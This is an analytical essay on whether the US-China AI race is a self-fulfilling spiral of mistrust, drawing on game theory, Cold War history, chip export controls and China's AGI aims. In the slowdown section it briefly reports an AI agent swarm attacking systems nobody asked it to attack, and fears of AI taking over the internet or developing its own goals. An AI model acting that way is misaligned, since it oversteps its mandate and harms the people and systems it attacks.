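American trust, the probability the Americans assign to China being a security seeker, has fallen from 80% to 62%. In the earlier stag hunt, where R is 4, T is 3, P is 2 and S is 0, a government needs to be about 67% sure that its rival is a security seeker before it cooperates. The Americans therefore race, even though they still think China is probably a security seeker.

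China sees the Americans racing and builds more. If either kind of China would have responded this way, the new construction is not evidence of which kind it is, and American trust should stay at 62%. But American officials who regard their own programme as harmless will not see the construction as a response. They will again assume there was only a 40% chance that a security seeker would have built so much, and their trust will fall to 39%, then to 20% after another round. In this example the first loss of trust is rational, and the later ones come from the misreading that Jervis describes.

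### How a spiral can end

Most spirals of hostility eventually stop, so a hostile act can't always make the next one more likely. Acemoglu and Wolitzky cite Northern Ireland, and France and Germany, as examples of conflicts that ended. In their model, a conflict that lasts long enough stops being evidence about the other side's character.

Two groups take turns to act, and each may consist of committed aggressors. The side whose turn it is sees only the other side's last act, and sometimes mistakes a peaceful act for a hostile one. It doesn't know how the conflict began. If there have been only one or two chances for a mistake, a hostile act probably means a hostile rival. After many turns, it's quite likely that one side misread a peaceful act and both have been retaliating ever since.

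The stag hunt payoffs above can serve as an example, with a 20% chance that the rival is a committed racer and a 10% chance that it will misread an act of restraint. A state that races gets 2, because its rival will see this and race too. A state that holds back gets 4 if the rival is a security seeker and reads the act correctly, and 0 otherwise. Holding back is therefore worthwhile if the state is at least 56% sure that its rival is a security seeker. (This is lower than 67% because the rival now moves second and can respond to what it sees.)

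| Turn at which a state sees a hostile act | Chance that the rival is a committed racer | Trust | What the state does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 71% | 29% | Races |
| 2 | 57% | 43% | Races |
| 3 | 48% | 52% | Races |
| 4 | 42% | 58% | Tries restraint |

On the fourth turn, the state tries restraint even though its rival has just made a hostile move. If the rival is a security seeker and reads this restraint correctly, cooperation resumes until the next mistake. If the rival is a committed racer, the state gets 0 and the racing continues.

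Spirals last longer, on average, when each side is more suspicious to begin with, when a side loses more by showing restraint alone, or when both gain less from joint restraint. If the chance of misreading fell from 10% to 1%, spirals would start less often, but a hostile-looking act would be much stronger evidence of a hostile rival. With these numbers, states would try restraint only on every thirtieth turn. Better intelligence could therefore make a spiral between the United States and China less likely to begin but harder to stop.

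The US and China can't count on this way out. The model depends on neither side knowing who started the conflict, since a government that learned it was responsible would see that its rival's hostility was only a response. American and Chinese officials have records to consult, but each side may be sure that the other started it, and in the model such confidence keeps a conflict going. The way out also requires stag hunt payoffs. Acemoglu and Wolitzky note that if both sides have prisoner's dilemma payoffs, the only equilibrium is permanent conflict. Finally, a spiral takes time to end, and there might not be enough time if one side reached AGI first and gained a lasting advantage.

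### The nuclear arms race as a perceptual dilemma

In *Perceptual Illusions and Military Realities* (1985), the psychologist Scott Plous examined whether the Cold War superpowers really had prisoner's dilemma preferences. He surveyed the United States Senate and a group standing in for the Soviet political elite, and reviewed official declarations from both countries. The results suggested what he called a perceptual dilemma, in which the two sides see the payoffs differently and neither sees them correctly.

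In a perceptual dilemma, as *The Nuclear Arms Race* (Plous, 1993) defines it, each side most prefers mutual arms reductions and least prefers disarming while the other arms, but believes the other would most like to be the only one armed. In AI terms, both governments have stag hunt preferences, but each thinks its rival would rather race alone. Each therefore expects the other to race, and races too. This differs from the chain of doubt that a few committed racers can set off, because here each side is confident in a mistaken belief about the other.

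For the 1993 paper, Plous asked members of the Australian Parliament and the Israeli Knesset to estimate what Soviet and American leaders preferred. Plous concluded that the perceptual dilemma described the arms race better than the prisoner's dilemma did, but also that the two countries' preferences had resembled a prisoner's dilemma for much of the Cold War, which would mean that those preferences changed over time.

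This evidence is only suggestive. Senators have reason to say they prefer mutual disarmament, whatever they would do in office. The Soviet answers in the 1985 survey came from stand-ins, and Australian and Israeli politicians could only report how the superpowers looked from outside.

An experiment gives some support to the distinction. In a second paper, *Perceptual Illusions and Military Realities*, Plous (1987) assigned people to one game or the other and varied the strategy they faced. Keeping to the status quo sustained competition in both games. A series of disarmament initiatives produced significantly more cooperation in the perceptual dilemma than in the prisoner's dilemma, as expected if the players' main problem was a false belief about each other.

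Researchers have studied the security dilemma in the United States and China, though not specifically for AI. In a 2024 study, Brutger, Kertzer and Quek ran experiments in both countries and found that the effect of taking the rival's perspective depends on what people already believe. To apply Plous's method to AI, a researcher would ask officials in Washington and Beijing to rank joint restraint, joint racing, racing alone and restraint alone, and then to guess how their counterparts would rank them. In a perceptual dilemma, one side's own ranking would differ from the other side's guess.

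### When distrust is accurate

The deterrence view, by contrast, assumes that the rival, whether China or the United States, is committed to racing. If so, distrust of that rival is justified and did not create the danger. Concessions would only give it a larger lead, while firmness may persuade it to back down. According to *What is Escalation?* (2024), aggressive acts may provoke more aggression or frighten the other side into submission, and scholars still disagree about which to expect.

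Jervis, who did much to explain the spiral, also warned against seeing one everywhere. Many British leaders thought misunderstanding had helped cause the First World War, and they were inclined to treat Hitler as a man with limited and legitimate grievances. Their policy might have worked well if Germany had wanted only security, but with Hitler it helped lead to disaster.

A state that races against a rival that only wants security loses the gains from joint restraint, while a state that holds back against a committed racer falls behind. Hawks and doves may therefore agree about the rival's intentions and still disagree about what to do, because they differ on how bad it would be to lose the race.

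A correct judgment of the other side's intentions may also go out of date. Jervis points out that leaders can't bind their successors, so a country that wants only security today may want more later. Chinese officials have the same reason to worry about the next American president.

### Evidence that could separate the two

A rival's build-up is weak evidence of its motives when a state seeking security and a state committed to racing would both have built. Acts that only one of them would take are better evidence. Jervis notes that governments pay special attention to a railway with no commercial value, or to weapons beyond what defence requires. In January 1939 Neville Chamberlain observed that Germany was already too strong for anyone to attack successfully, and asked why it wanted more arms. That was a reasonable question, but Jervis warns that such inferences often go wrong because states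 underestimate how threatening they look to others. Motives are even harder to infer in AI, since nearly every data centre has some commercial value. A large computing cluster that served no customers and worked only on offensive cyber operations would be more revealing.

Restraint can also reveal a state's intentions. A state that would find a long race very costly has a strong reason to hold back to show that it means no harm. But outsiders may be unable to tell whether China, for example, is holding back by choice or is just short of chips.

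A more direct test is to change one's own behaviour and see what happens. Merton cited evidence of this kind from American labour unions, which excluded Black workers on the grounds that they were strikebreakers. In industries where unions began to admit Black workers, strikebreaking by them almost disappeared, which suggested that exclusion had caused the strikebreaking.

Suppose the United States slowed down for six months in a limited and visible way, and that a security seeker would match this with 70% probability and a committed racer with 10%. If American officials were initially 62% confident that China was a security seeker, their confidence would rise to 92% if China matched the slowdown and fall to 35% if it didn't. They would have learned almost nothing from six more months of racing, because either kind of rival would probably have raced in return. The test is weaker if a committed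 racer can easily pretend to slow down.

The timing and direction of changes in a country's programme also help distinguish a spiral from a committed racer. In a spiral, the programme should grow after the rival's does, particularly in areas where the country feels threatened, and slow when the threat recedes, whereas a committed racer's programme would follow its own plans and resources. Internal documents explaining a decision are better evidence than speeches, though they usually become public only decades later.

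Both views may also exaggerate how much the two countries are responding to each other. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* distinguishes an arms race, in which each side reacts to the other, from parallel modernisation, in which both acquire the same technology for their own reasons. American and Chinese companies might build data centres at the same time because customers want AI, in which case their spending would rise together even if neither government feared the other.

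## Whether mutual fear has driven the US and Chinese programmes

American and Chinese officials have each described the other country's AI as a threat, but those statements alone don't show that fear drove either programme. The race is a self-fulfilling prophecy in Merton's sense only if three things are true.

1. One side's belief about the other was false or exaggerated when it formed.
2. The belief changed what that side did.
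3. The change pushed the other side towards the behaviour the first side had feared.

Distrust was self-fulfilling only if one country wrongly believed the other was racing, acted on that belief, and so led the other to do something it would not otherwise have done. If the belief was accurate, the two countries are ordinary rivals. If the other country would have done the same anyway, the mistake may have done harm but did not cause the race.

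### The missile gap as a comparison

The United States made a mistake of this kind about Soviet missiles. In August 1958, ten months after the launch of Sputnik, American intelligence agencies judged that the Soviet Union could have 500 intercontinental missiles in 1961, or 1962 at the latest. Satellite photographs later gave the agencies a much better view.

| Source | Soviet intercontinental missiles in 1961 |
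|---|---|
| US intelligence estimate, August 1958 | Up to 500 |
| US intelligence estimate, September 1961 | 10 to 25 launchers |
| Actual number | About 4 |

The 1958 figure was more than a hundred times too high, but the effect of this false belief on policy is hard to judge. John F. Kennedy campaigned on the missile gap in 1960, but his defence secretary, Robert McNamara, told reporters within weeks of taking office that there was no gap. The United States still built 1,000 Minuteman missiles. In 1967 McNamara said the United States would not have needed such a large arsenal if it had known more about Soviet plans, and that the Soviet build-up was partly a reaction to the American one. By about 1970 the Soviet Union had more intercontinental missiles than the United States. It might have built many of them anyway, because it had been far behind during the Cuban missile crisis.

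Chinese AI models really are within months of American ones, but American officials may have been wrong to assume that China was trying to reach AGI first. Some claims about quantities do resemble those made about the missile gap. Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, told a House subcommittee that China was spending three times more than the United States on AI, according to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*. If he was including private investment, he was badly wrong, because American companies were spending far more than Chinese ones.

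### From China's 2017 plan to the chip controls

In July 2017 China's State Council published a plan to make the country the global leader in AI by 2030. Transformer dates American fears of losing an AI race from that announcement. The defence contractor Booz Allen and the think tank CSIS soon described a technological contest that might matter more than the space race.

Americans who believed that China wanted to lead in AI were right, because the State Council had said so in its plan. But *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) notes that the plan also spoke of "creating a safer, more comfortable and convenient society", and a country can want to lead an industry without wanting to dominate the world.

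The fear took some years to change policy. The first Trump administration dropped its predecessor's broader work on AI to concentrate on military and cybersecurity spending, but it isn't clear that China was the reason. The link is much clearer in 2021, when the National Security Commission on AI, chaired by the former Google chief Eric Schmidt, said that China's plans and progress "should concern all Americans". It called for a fivefold rise in the Pentagon's AI spending and tighter controls on exports of chip-making equipment.

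In October 2022 the Commerce Department cut Chinese buyers off from the most advanced AI chips and much of the equipment for making them. Three weeks earlier Jake Sullivan, the national security adviser, had said that the United States should keep "as large of a lead as possible" in such technologies. Fear of China clearly shaped this policy. The fear became more specific after ChatGPT came out that November. Senior officials began to worry that AGI was close and that whoever reached it first would dominate for good. Axios later reported that every move by the Biden administration had been "calculated to keep China from beating us to the AI punch".

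It was reasonable to fear that China's armed forces would use advanced chips if they could get them. The fear that the Chinese government was trying to reach AGI first was more likely to be exaggerated, because there was much less evidence for it.

China was already pushing to make its own chips. The state had set up a national chip fund in 2014, and in 2015 its "Made in China 2025" programme set targets for replacing foreign technology. Two larger funds followed.

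| National chip fund | Size, billion yuan | Increase on the previous fund |
|---|---|---|
| 2014 | 139 | |
| 2019 | 204 | 47% |
| 2024 | 344 | 69% |

The effort was already growing before the 2022 controls, and it grew faster after them. Some of the earlier growth may also have been a reaction to American pressure, since the second fund came a few months after the United States restricted sales to the Chinese company Huawei.

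The second Trump administration provided a better test when it loosened the controls several times and, in December 2025, moved to let Nvidia sell its H200 chip to China under certain conditions. Rendall and colleagues take this as a sign that the US government has not consistently been racing. If American pressure alone had been driving China's programme, Chinese companies should have gone back to buying American chips. Instead they ordered few H200s, which Bessent attributed to their effort to build their own supply chain. China may have wanted self-sufficiency all along. It may also be unwilling to depend again on a supplier it has lost once, in which case its distrust has outlasted the policy that caused it.

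In one respect, the controls made what American officials feared less likely, because they left Chinese companies short of the computing power they would need to race for AGI. ChinaTalk's *How China Hopes to Build AGI Through Self-Improvement* describes a Chinese approach to AGI shaped by that shortage, in which researchers expect intelligence to come more from contact with the physical world than from software that rewrites itself. But the controls also gave China a stronger reason to build a chip industry that Washington can't influence. David Sacks, as White House AI adviser, argued that it would be better for Chinese AI to run on American chips than to push China into making its own. So the controls probably slowed Chinese AI while making China more determined to do without American parts. They come closer to a self-fulfilling prophecy than any other American measure, but they fit that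 description only in part.

### From the "Manhattan Project" proposal to the Action Plan

In November 2024, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission made a "Manhattan Project-like program" for AGI its top recommendation to Congress. Obsolete's *China Hawks are Manufacturing an AI Arms Race*, published the same day, called the evidence behind the recommendation "threadbare".

In 2017, according to Transformer's account of a New Yorker report, OpenAI's Sam Altman warned American intelligence officials that China had an "AGI Manhattan Project" and said his company would need billions in public money to keep up. One official later concluded that this was a sales pitch. Seven years later, the commission proposed that the United States build the kind of programme Altman had attributed to China.

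The proposal seems to have had little effect on either government. In October 2026 Rendall and colleagues still saw nothing like the secrecy and technology controls of the nuclear arms race, and China did not announce a matching project. China did show signs of wariness. For example, *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) cites a Reuters report that China had told its AI leaders to avoid travelling to the United States for security reasons. But the commission was only one possible cause. In an October 2024 essay, Dario Amodei had described a strategy in which allied democracies would scale up AI quickly and restrict their rivals' access to chips. Authoritarian countries would then have to choose between becoming democracies to share the benefits and facing a superior army. A Chinese official could feel threatened by an accurate reading of that essay.

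DeepSeek released its R1 model on January 20, 2025, the day President Trump took office and revoked Biden's executive order on AI. Hannas, Chang and Chou, at Georgetown University, write that R1's success made observers around the world reassess China's position in the race for AGI. Sacks said R1 showed that Trump was right to revoke the order, because it had "hamstrung" American companies. R1 gave the administration a better argument for the decision but is very unlikely to have caused it, since both came on the same day and the Republican platform had promised the repeal six months earlier.

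The administration's AI Action Plan followed in July 2025. It states that "it is imperative that the United States and its allies win this race", and it called for removing regulatory barriers, building data centres faster and discouraging state AI laws. The plan justified this change of policy by rivalry, but the rivalry was not mainly about AGI. Sacks defined winning as getting the world to run on American technology, and Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser, had dismissed the idea that AGI was imminent.

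The best evidence that the plan affected China comes from Samm Sacks, a researcher at the think tank New America, who was at an AI conference in Shanghai when the plan came out. A Chinese participant there said that its opening line, about a race for "global dominance", made life very hard for people in China who were arguing for safety guardrails. A spiral would work this way inside a government, by weakening the people who favour restraint. Something similar has happened in Washington, where conservatives criticised Senator Bernie Sanders in 2026 for appearing on a panel with two Chinese scientists.

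But one remark at a conference is weak evidence about Chinese policy, and the policy documents don't show a similar shift. Three days after the Action Plan came out, China proposed a global organisation for cooperation on AI. Its "AI+" initiative for spreading AI through the economy, published that August, doesn't mention AGI or superintelligence. Premier Li Qiang had announced AI+ in March 2024, well before the Action Plan, so it can't have begun as a response to the plan.

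### The chip curbs of November 2026

On November 16, 2026, three days before Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, the Commerce Department issued a rule called "Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors". Companies in Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil now need American licences to import the most advanced chips. Data centres anywhere need one to provide large amounts of computing power on such chips to companies headquartered in China. Beijing accused Washington of using national security as a pretext and promised to take any necessary countermeasures, according to *China-US tech tensions flare ahead of Trump-Xi talks* (2026).

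The rule is the latest step in a sequence that began in 2022, when the United States stopped selling China its best chips. Chinese companies then rented the same chips in Malaysian and Thai data centres, and smugglers moved others across borders. American officials treated this as evasion and tightened the rules, and Beijing threatened to retaliate. Each side was responding to the other, as in a spiral, but both were right about the facts, since Chinese companies were using the chips and the United States was trying to stop them. It is unclear whether either side misjudged the other's purpose, because civilian and military AI run on the same chips.

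There were also domestic reasons for the rule. The Straits Times' *US to curb China’s access to AI chips* (2026) describes a Commerce Department "scrambling" to look tough after reports that it had ignored chip smuggling, and adds that Trump often threatens or punishes China's technology sector just before meeting Xi. But the Commerce Department said the Treasury and the National Security Council had written the rule and ordered its release, according to The Korea Times' *US to curb China's access to AI chips* (2026), so the department's embarrassment can't be the whole explanation. The rule also loosened some restrictions by formally ending a Biden-era system of worldwide licensing and exempting systems used by online retailers and social media companies.

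Three days later the two leaders were holding hands and hugging. Xi met Trump at the airport, which he had never done for a foreign leader, and Trump said that as long as the two of them were in charge "we are never going to have a problem" (Ng, 2026, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*). The warmth suggests that a hostile step on chips need not spread at once to the rest of the relationship, though it doesn't show that the dispute was harmless, since Beijing could still retaliate.

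### Has China been racing for AGI?

American fears that China was racing for AGI could be self-fulfilling only if China was not already doing so. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI risk at the University of Cambridge, argues in "The Most Dangerous Fiction" (2025) that it was not. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* quotes him as writing that the story of a US–China race for dominance started as a fiction and in important ways still is one. A race requires both sides to be trying to win, and he finds that almost all of the people promoting this story are in the West. He says the actual race to AGI is mostly between American companies.

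The Chinese state's behaviour supports him. A serious national attempt to reach AGI by the usual method of training ever larger models would require concentrating scarce chips in a few places, and Transformer reports no concerted move to do that. China's chief planning agency has compared AI to the steam engine and electricity, technologies that a country spreads as widely as it can. The five-year plan of March 2026 mentions exploring paths to general AI but does not commit to any. VandeHei (2026), in *Inside China's mind on AI*, says China's goal is to integrate AI across 90% of the economy by 2030. Osaji (2026), in *China Is Running a Different AI Race*, sees a strategy built on cheap, open models that other countries will adopt.

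Several writers have reached this conclusion, but not independently. Transformer's article draws on a paper that its author wrote with Ó hÉigeartaigh and others, and Rendall and colleagues quote him when they say that China isn't obviously trying to beat the United States to superintelligence.

Others reply that people have mistaken China's interest in practical uses for a lack of interest in AGI. The Jamestown Foundation (2025), an American research organisation that follows China closely, describes a division of labour in which the state builds computing centres and funds research while companies such as Alibaba and ByteDance turn breakthroughs into products. Alibaba's Eddie Wu has called superintelligence the "ultimate goal". On this account, the lack of a single Chinese Manhattan Project is weak evidence that China isn't pursuing AGI, because China doesn't organise its AI development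 that way. A 2026 article in The Wire China adds that two recent models, Kimi K3 and GLM 5.2, shocked people who thought Chinese labs weren't working at the frontier.

The evidence on this side grew during 2026. In March Luo Fuli, who leads AI model development at Xiaomi, told policymakers and investors that "self-evolution" would be the biggest trend of the coming year and that there was already a practical way to achieve it (Chow, 2026, *China races against US for AI's holy grail*). By November Zhipu, another leading lab, wanted its next model to be "fully self-training", according to the blogger jacquesthibs (2026, *Trump on superintelligence*). His impression is that Chinese companies now believe in AGI but not yet in superintelligence.

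In July Huang Ping, a public policy scholar in Shenzhen, called the contest with the United States a "knockout game" that threatened China's security (Zhou (2026), in *Why AI race with US is a ‘knockout game’*). But he also complained that China's best AI researchers were stuck in state universities under rigid bureaucratic targets, and he wanted leading companies to take over basic research. If he is right, China had not yet organised itself to win the contest.

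Considering Chinese companies and the Chinese state separately resolves much of the disagreement. Some of the companies are trying to build AGI, with far less money than their American rivals. Zhipu had raised about $2 billion from investors and its stock market listing, while Microsoft alone had put $13 billion into OpenAI. The state is racing too, but mainly to get AI into factories, offices and foreign markets. There is little sign that it has made reaching AGI first a national goal. American officials in 2022 and 2024 therefore probably exaggerated China's aims, though the same belief would be less exaggerated today.

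It is much harder to show that American policy caused the change. Chinese labs had a commercial reason to copy whatever worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, and models everywhere were becoming good enough to help with AI research. If fear of the United States were the main cause, the state would probably lead and the companies would follow, but so far the companies have been ahead.

Greater belief in AGI may not lead China to race. On November 16, the day of the new chip rule, the Communist Party's theoretical journal *Qiushi* warned that in an "intelligence explosion" AI could develop goals of its own and threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment called this the strongest language on the subject in such an authoritative publication, though the article didn't call for a slowdown. China's new AI safety framework also warns that AI may begin to accelerate its own progress (Thorbecke,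 2026, *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?*). A government that believes these warnings might try to reach AGI first, or it might want every country to slow down.

Beijing's handling of its first really dangerous model should be informative. ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment* describes a hypothetical Chinese equivalent of Mythos, the powerful Anthropic model whose release was at first restricted. Officials could let its developer publish it, give ministries and trusted companies access first, or keep it inside labs and government. Keeping it inside would look most like the secret programme that American officials have feared, but a government worried about safety might do the same.

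### Commerce, ambition and lobbying

Most of the money in the race comes from companies, which have reasons to spend it whether or not the two governments fear each other. In a paper for the Hoover Institution (2026), the historian Niall Ferguson counts two "barely controlled" races, one between about five companies and the other between the superpowers. In *Forged in a Knife Fight*, Lin (2026) calls the commercial race within China brutal, and Thorbecke cites a count of nearly 1,000 Chinese large language models. This domestic competition would push Chinese companies to move quickly even without American rivals.

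Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* gives fear a larger role, and attributes hundreds of billions of dollars of investment to the belief that the first country to reach AGI will gain a lasting advantage. Some investors may well believe this, but an investor would have the same reason to spend if they expected the first *company* to reach AGI to take the whole market. The rival they feared would then more likely be Google than China.

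China also has reasons to develop AI that don't involve a rival. Its population has fallen for four years running, and it has nearly as many people over 60 as the United States has people, which gives it a good reason to want robots. More than half of the industrial robots installed worldwide in 2024 went to China. VandeHei also points to poverty outside the big cities, a five-year housing slump and weak demand at home. In his account, Chinese leaders worry most about AI that turns people against the Party. The head of China's spy agency warned in September 2026 of "cognitive warfare against China", so fear of foreigners plays some part, but this is different from the fear of losing a race to AGI.

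American companies also have commercial reasons to talk about China that have little to do with fear. Mark Zuckerberg told the Senate in 2018, after a scandal over Facebook users' data, that restricting facial recognition would let Chinese competitors get ahead. In 2024 a website paid for by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz said that a California bill requiring safety tests would "let China take the lead on AI". OpenAI's advice on the Action Plan mentioned China more than 30 times and attached it to every proposal, including looser copyright rules for training data. Palantir and Scale AI cited China when they called for more military spending on AI, and both won large Pentagon contracts.

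Some of these people are surely sincere, but companies cite China in support of opposing policies. Anthropic uses it to argue for tighter chip controls, while Nvidia, which sells the chips, says that America wins by sharing its technology with the world. Their policy preferences follow their interests and their views about AGI more closely than any shared estimate of the Chinese threat.

The argument doesn't always persuade politicians, either. Supporters of a federal ban on state AI laws ran adverts saying "we can't let China get the upper hand", as Lawfare reports, but in July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to strip such a ban from a budget bill. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the California safety bill, but his main stated objection was that it singled out the largest models regardless of how people used them. Fear of China has made regulation harder to pass in the United States, but so has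 a good deal of ordinary lobbying.

### Does military spending look like an arms race?

If fear were driving the two armed forces, it might show in their budgets. In *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory*, Paul Scharre objects to the term "arms race" on the basis of a definition from the political scientist Michael Wallace. In an arms race, the military spending of two or more countries grows abnormally fast at the same time, because of their rivalry and not for domestic reasons. Wallace put normal growth at 4 to 5% a year after inflation, and growth in an arms race at over 10%, sometimes as high as 25%.

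Scharre found nothing like that. One estimate put the Pentagon's spending on AI research and development at $5 billion in fiscal 2020, or about 0.7% of its budget. AI spending has grown quickly since then. Transformer reports that the Pentagon's request for AI rose from roughly $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024, about 31% a year. For fiscal 2026 the Pentagon asked for $13.4 billion for autonomous systems, which include many drones. These three measures cover different things, so they don't form a single trend.

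A growth rate of 31% would pass Wallace's threshold, but the threshold applies to military spending as a whole. If the Pentagon had tripled the $5 billion of 2020, its total budget would have risen by only 1.4%. The $13.4 billion was also about 1.4% of its 2026 budget request. China publishes no comparable figure for military AI, but its announced defence budget rose by 7.2% in each year from 2023 to 2025. That is faster than Wallace's normal rate but below his threshold for an arms race, so Scharre's objection still holds.

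It applies much less to the race for AGI, where most of the spending is private. The world's new computing capacity doubles every nine months, or grows about 150% a year. That rate is abnormal, but armies aren't buying most of the capacity, and Wallace's definition excludes growth with domestic causes.

Scharre still thinks the competition carries risks, because believing in a race could be enough to make armed forces cut corners on testing. His example is the V-22 Osprey, an American military aircraft that takes off like a helicopter and flies like a plane. Under pressure to keep to a schedule, its developers ran only 33 of 103 planned tests of a dangerous aerodynamic effect. In April 2000 that effect caused a crash that killed 19 people. The programme's manager blamed a funding deadline for the missing tests, and Scharre worries that fear of a rival could likewise lead developers to skip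 tests of military AI.

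## Offers to slow down, government talks and why they are doubted

If fear drives even part of the race, one government could try to calm the other by showing that it would rather not race. A promise isn't enough, because a government committed to racing could make the same promise. Political scientist Andrew Kydd's *Trust and Mistrust in International Relations* (2005) argues that a state can earn trust with a costly signal, which is an act that would be worthwhile for a state seeking security but not for one committed to racing.

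In Kydd's model, two states deal with each other twice, first over something small and then over something large. A state that cooperates in the first round risks only a limited loss, but an untrustworthy state might cooperate then in order to cheat in the second. The first step therefore has to be large enough to deter an untrustworthy state from pretending, but small enough that a trustworthy state will still risk it.

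### What makes an offer believable

In the stag hunt from earlier sections, joint restraint is worth 4 to each side, racing alone 3, joint racing 2 and restraint alone 0. Suppose a convincing American offer would lead China to trust the United States and hold back. If the United States is a security seeker, the offer moves it from joint racing to joint restraint, a gain of 2. A committed racer would keep racing after China stopped and would gain only 1, because the extra value it places on racing is the same whether or not China races. An offer that lowers the American payoff by 1.5 is therefore worth making only if it is sincere.

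Any sacrifice between 1 and 2 would work, but this range disappears if the gain from racing alone is large. If a committed racer valued racing alone at 3 more than joint racing, it would give up as much as 3 to win China's trust, while a security seeker would still give up at most 2. A dishonest government would then be willing to make any offer that an honest one would make. Offers backed by a sacrifice are therefore least reliable when governments expect the first country to reach AGI to dominate.

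Most real offers fall somewhere in between, giving some evidence of which kind of government made them but not proof. Suppose Chinese officials think there is a 50% chance that the United States is a security seeker, and that 80% of security seekers would make a certain offer. How much the offer changes their trust depends on how many committed racers would also make it.

| Committed racers who would make the offer | Trust after the offer | Trust if no offer comes |
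|---|---|---|
| 60% | 57% | 33% |
| 10% | 89% | 18% |

In the first row, for example, trust after the offer is 0.5 × 0.8 / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.6), or 57%. In this stag hunt, a government needs about 67% trust in its rival before it holds back, so China would keep racing after the first-row offer but not after the second-row offer. Three first-row offers would raise trust to 70% if each were independent evidence. They probably wouldn't be, because a committed racer that saw an advantage in making one offer would see the same advantage in making the next.

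Kydd applies the theory to the end of the Cold War. When Mikhail Gorbachev stopped Soviet nuclear tests in 1985, the Reagan administration dismissed the move as propaganda, partly because the Soviet Union had just finished a round of tests. In December 1988 Gorbachev announced that he would cut the Soviet armed forces by 500,000 troops and withdraw thousands of tanks from Eastern Europe. This was much better evidence of peaceful intentions, because a government planning to invade Western Europe would have needed those tanks.

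The psychologist Charles Osgood proposed a less risky way to start cooperating in *An Alternative to War or Surrender* (1962). A state announces a small concession, carries it out on schedule without waiting for a deal, and invites its rival to reciprocate. The next step can be larger if the rival does. If the rival takes advantage instead, the state responds just enough to restore its position and tries again later. The state keeps its ability to retaliate throughout, and each step has to reduce the threat as the *rival* sees it.

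President Kennedy did something similar in June 1963, when he announced that the United States would not test nuclear weapons in the atmosphere as long as other countries didn't. Within two months the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain had signed a treaty banning such tests. Kennedy gave up rather little by pausing, since the United States had carried out a large series of tests the year before, and both superpowers went on testing underground.

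### A slowdown joined to chip restrictions

In AI, the closest thing to such an offer came from a company. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, gave two reasons for slowing down: AI had been speeding up its own development since about the summer, and a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked computer systems nobody had asked them to attack. Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet. He thought an extra year or two of safety research could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong.

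The plan has three steps. First, AI companies would give outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees, so that the evaluators could confirm what the companies were doing. Companies in democracies would then agree on safety standards and on limits to the speed of development. Finally, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they could check compliance. Anthropic committed to the first step immediately. Amodei proposed giving companies time to make each model safe, without halting training.

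Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of SpaceX endorsed the essay. Altman also slowed his company's development that month, writing, "No amount of American competitive pressure should justify recklessness", according to ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026).

In the same essay, Amodei asked Washington not to sell China powerful AI chips or the equipment for making them, and to crack down on smuggling and on Chinese companies' remote use of foreign data centres (Stan, 2026, *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*). He expected these measures to widen the American lead significantly over the next three to five years.

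Amodei argued that if American companies slow down by more than their lead, Chinese projects will overtake them. *The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026) quotes him on two dangers of a Chinese lead. Projects tied to the Chinese Communist Party would run the same risks of losing control of AI that American companies were trying to prevent. Even if those projects avoided disaster, China could dominate democracies militarily, for example with AI-driven drones. Anthropic also says the Party already uses AI for censorship, repression of dissidents and hacking of governments and companies abroad.

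Suppose American companies are eight months ahead and drop to half speed. They lose half a month of their lead every month, so China catches up after 16 months. If chip restrictions also cut China's progress to three quarters of its present speed, the lead lasts 32 months. On this reasoning, the proposal's restrictions on China make it safe for America to slow down. In the terms of the game, they raise S, the payoff for restraint while the other side races.

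But the calculation treats China's speed as independent of America's. tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026), in *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, separate what China develops with its own chips, talent and data from what it gets from the United States through smuggled chips, espionage and distillation of American models. If much of China's progress comes from the United States, slower American progress would leave less to copy, and the gap would close more slowly than the example implies. American companies would then have room to slow down even without tighter controls. Nobody has measured the two shares well enough to say how much they could slow down.

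Some evidence supports Amodei's worry about Chinese safety work. Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute told Thompson (2026), in *How China Thinks About AI*, that Chinese labs see themselves as fast followers. They expect American labs to solve the hard problems of alignment and security, and think they can use the results. A lab with that plan would have little reason to slow down, and might be badly prepared if it took the lead.

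### How China replied

Reports differ on which ministry answered first. Stan reports that the commerce ministry called the essay further proof that the United States is "pursuing technological hegemony in AI". BNN Bloomberg's *China bristles at Anthropic CEO’s ‘fearmongering’ about its AI development* (2026), an Associated Press story, attributes the official reply to the foreign ministry. The foreign ministry's involvement is well supported, because Qi (2026), in *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict*, a report in the state-backed Global Times, also quotes its spokesperson, Guo Jiakun, who said fear-mongering and confrontation would only hamper efforts to govern AI. Both ministries may have replied, but either way, Stan observes, Beijing treated an executive's blog post as though it were White House policy.

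A Global Times editorial called the essay a "Cold War playbook" for holding back Chinese AI and shutting China out of global rule-making, according to The Straits Times' *China’s Global Times blasts Anthropic’s calls to slow AI* (2026). The editorial also argued that excluding China from AI innovation would increase the risk that someone loses control of the technology.

Chinese experts had more specific objections. In Global Times' *Anthropic CEO's China-targeted AI curbs driven by commercial interests* (2026), the telecoms commentator Xiang Ligang said Amodei contradicted himself by admitting that a global slowdown needed China while asking for restrictions on China. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University pointed out that Anthropic competes with Chinese open models. Ma Jihua, a telecoms analyst, predicted that no company would really slow down, because "they all want others to slow down while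 they keep running".

Suspicion of commercial motives isn't limited to China. The American critic Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, accepts that a commercial race to the bottom is dangerous but notes that Anthropic was winning that race and preparing to sell shares to the public. A leading company can gain from rules that preserve the current ranking, whether or not its chief executive is sincere.

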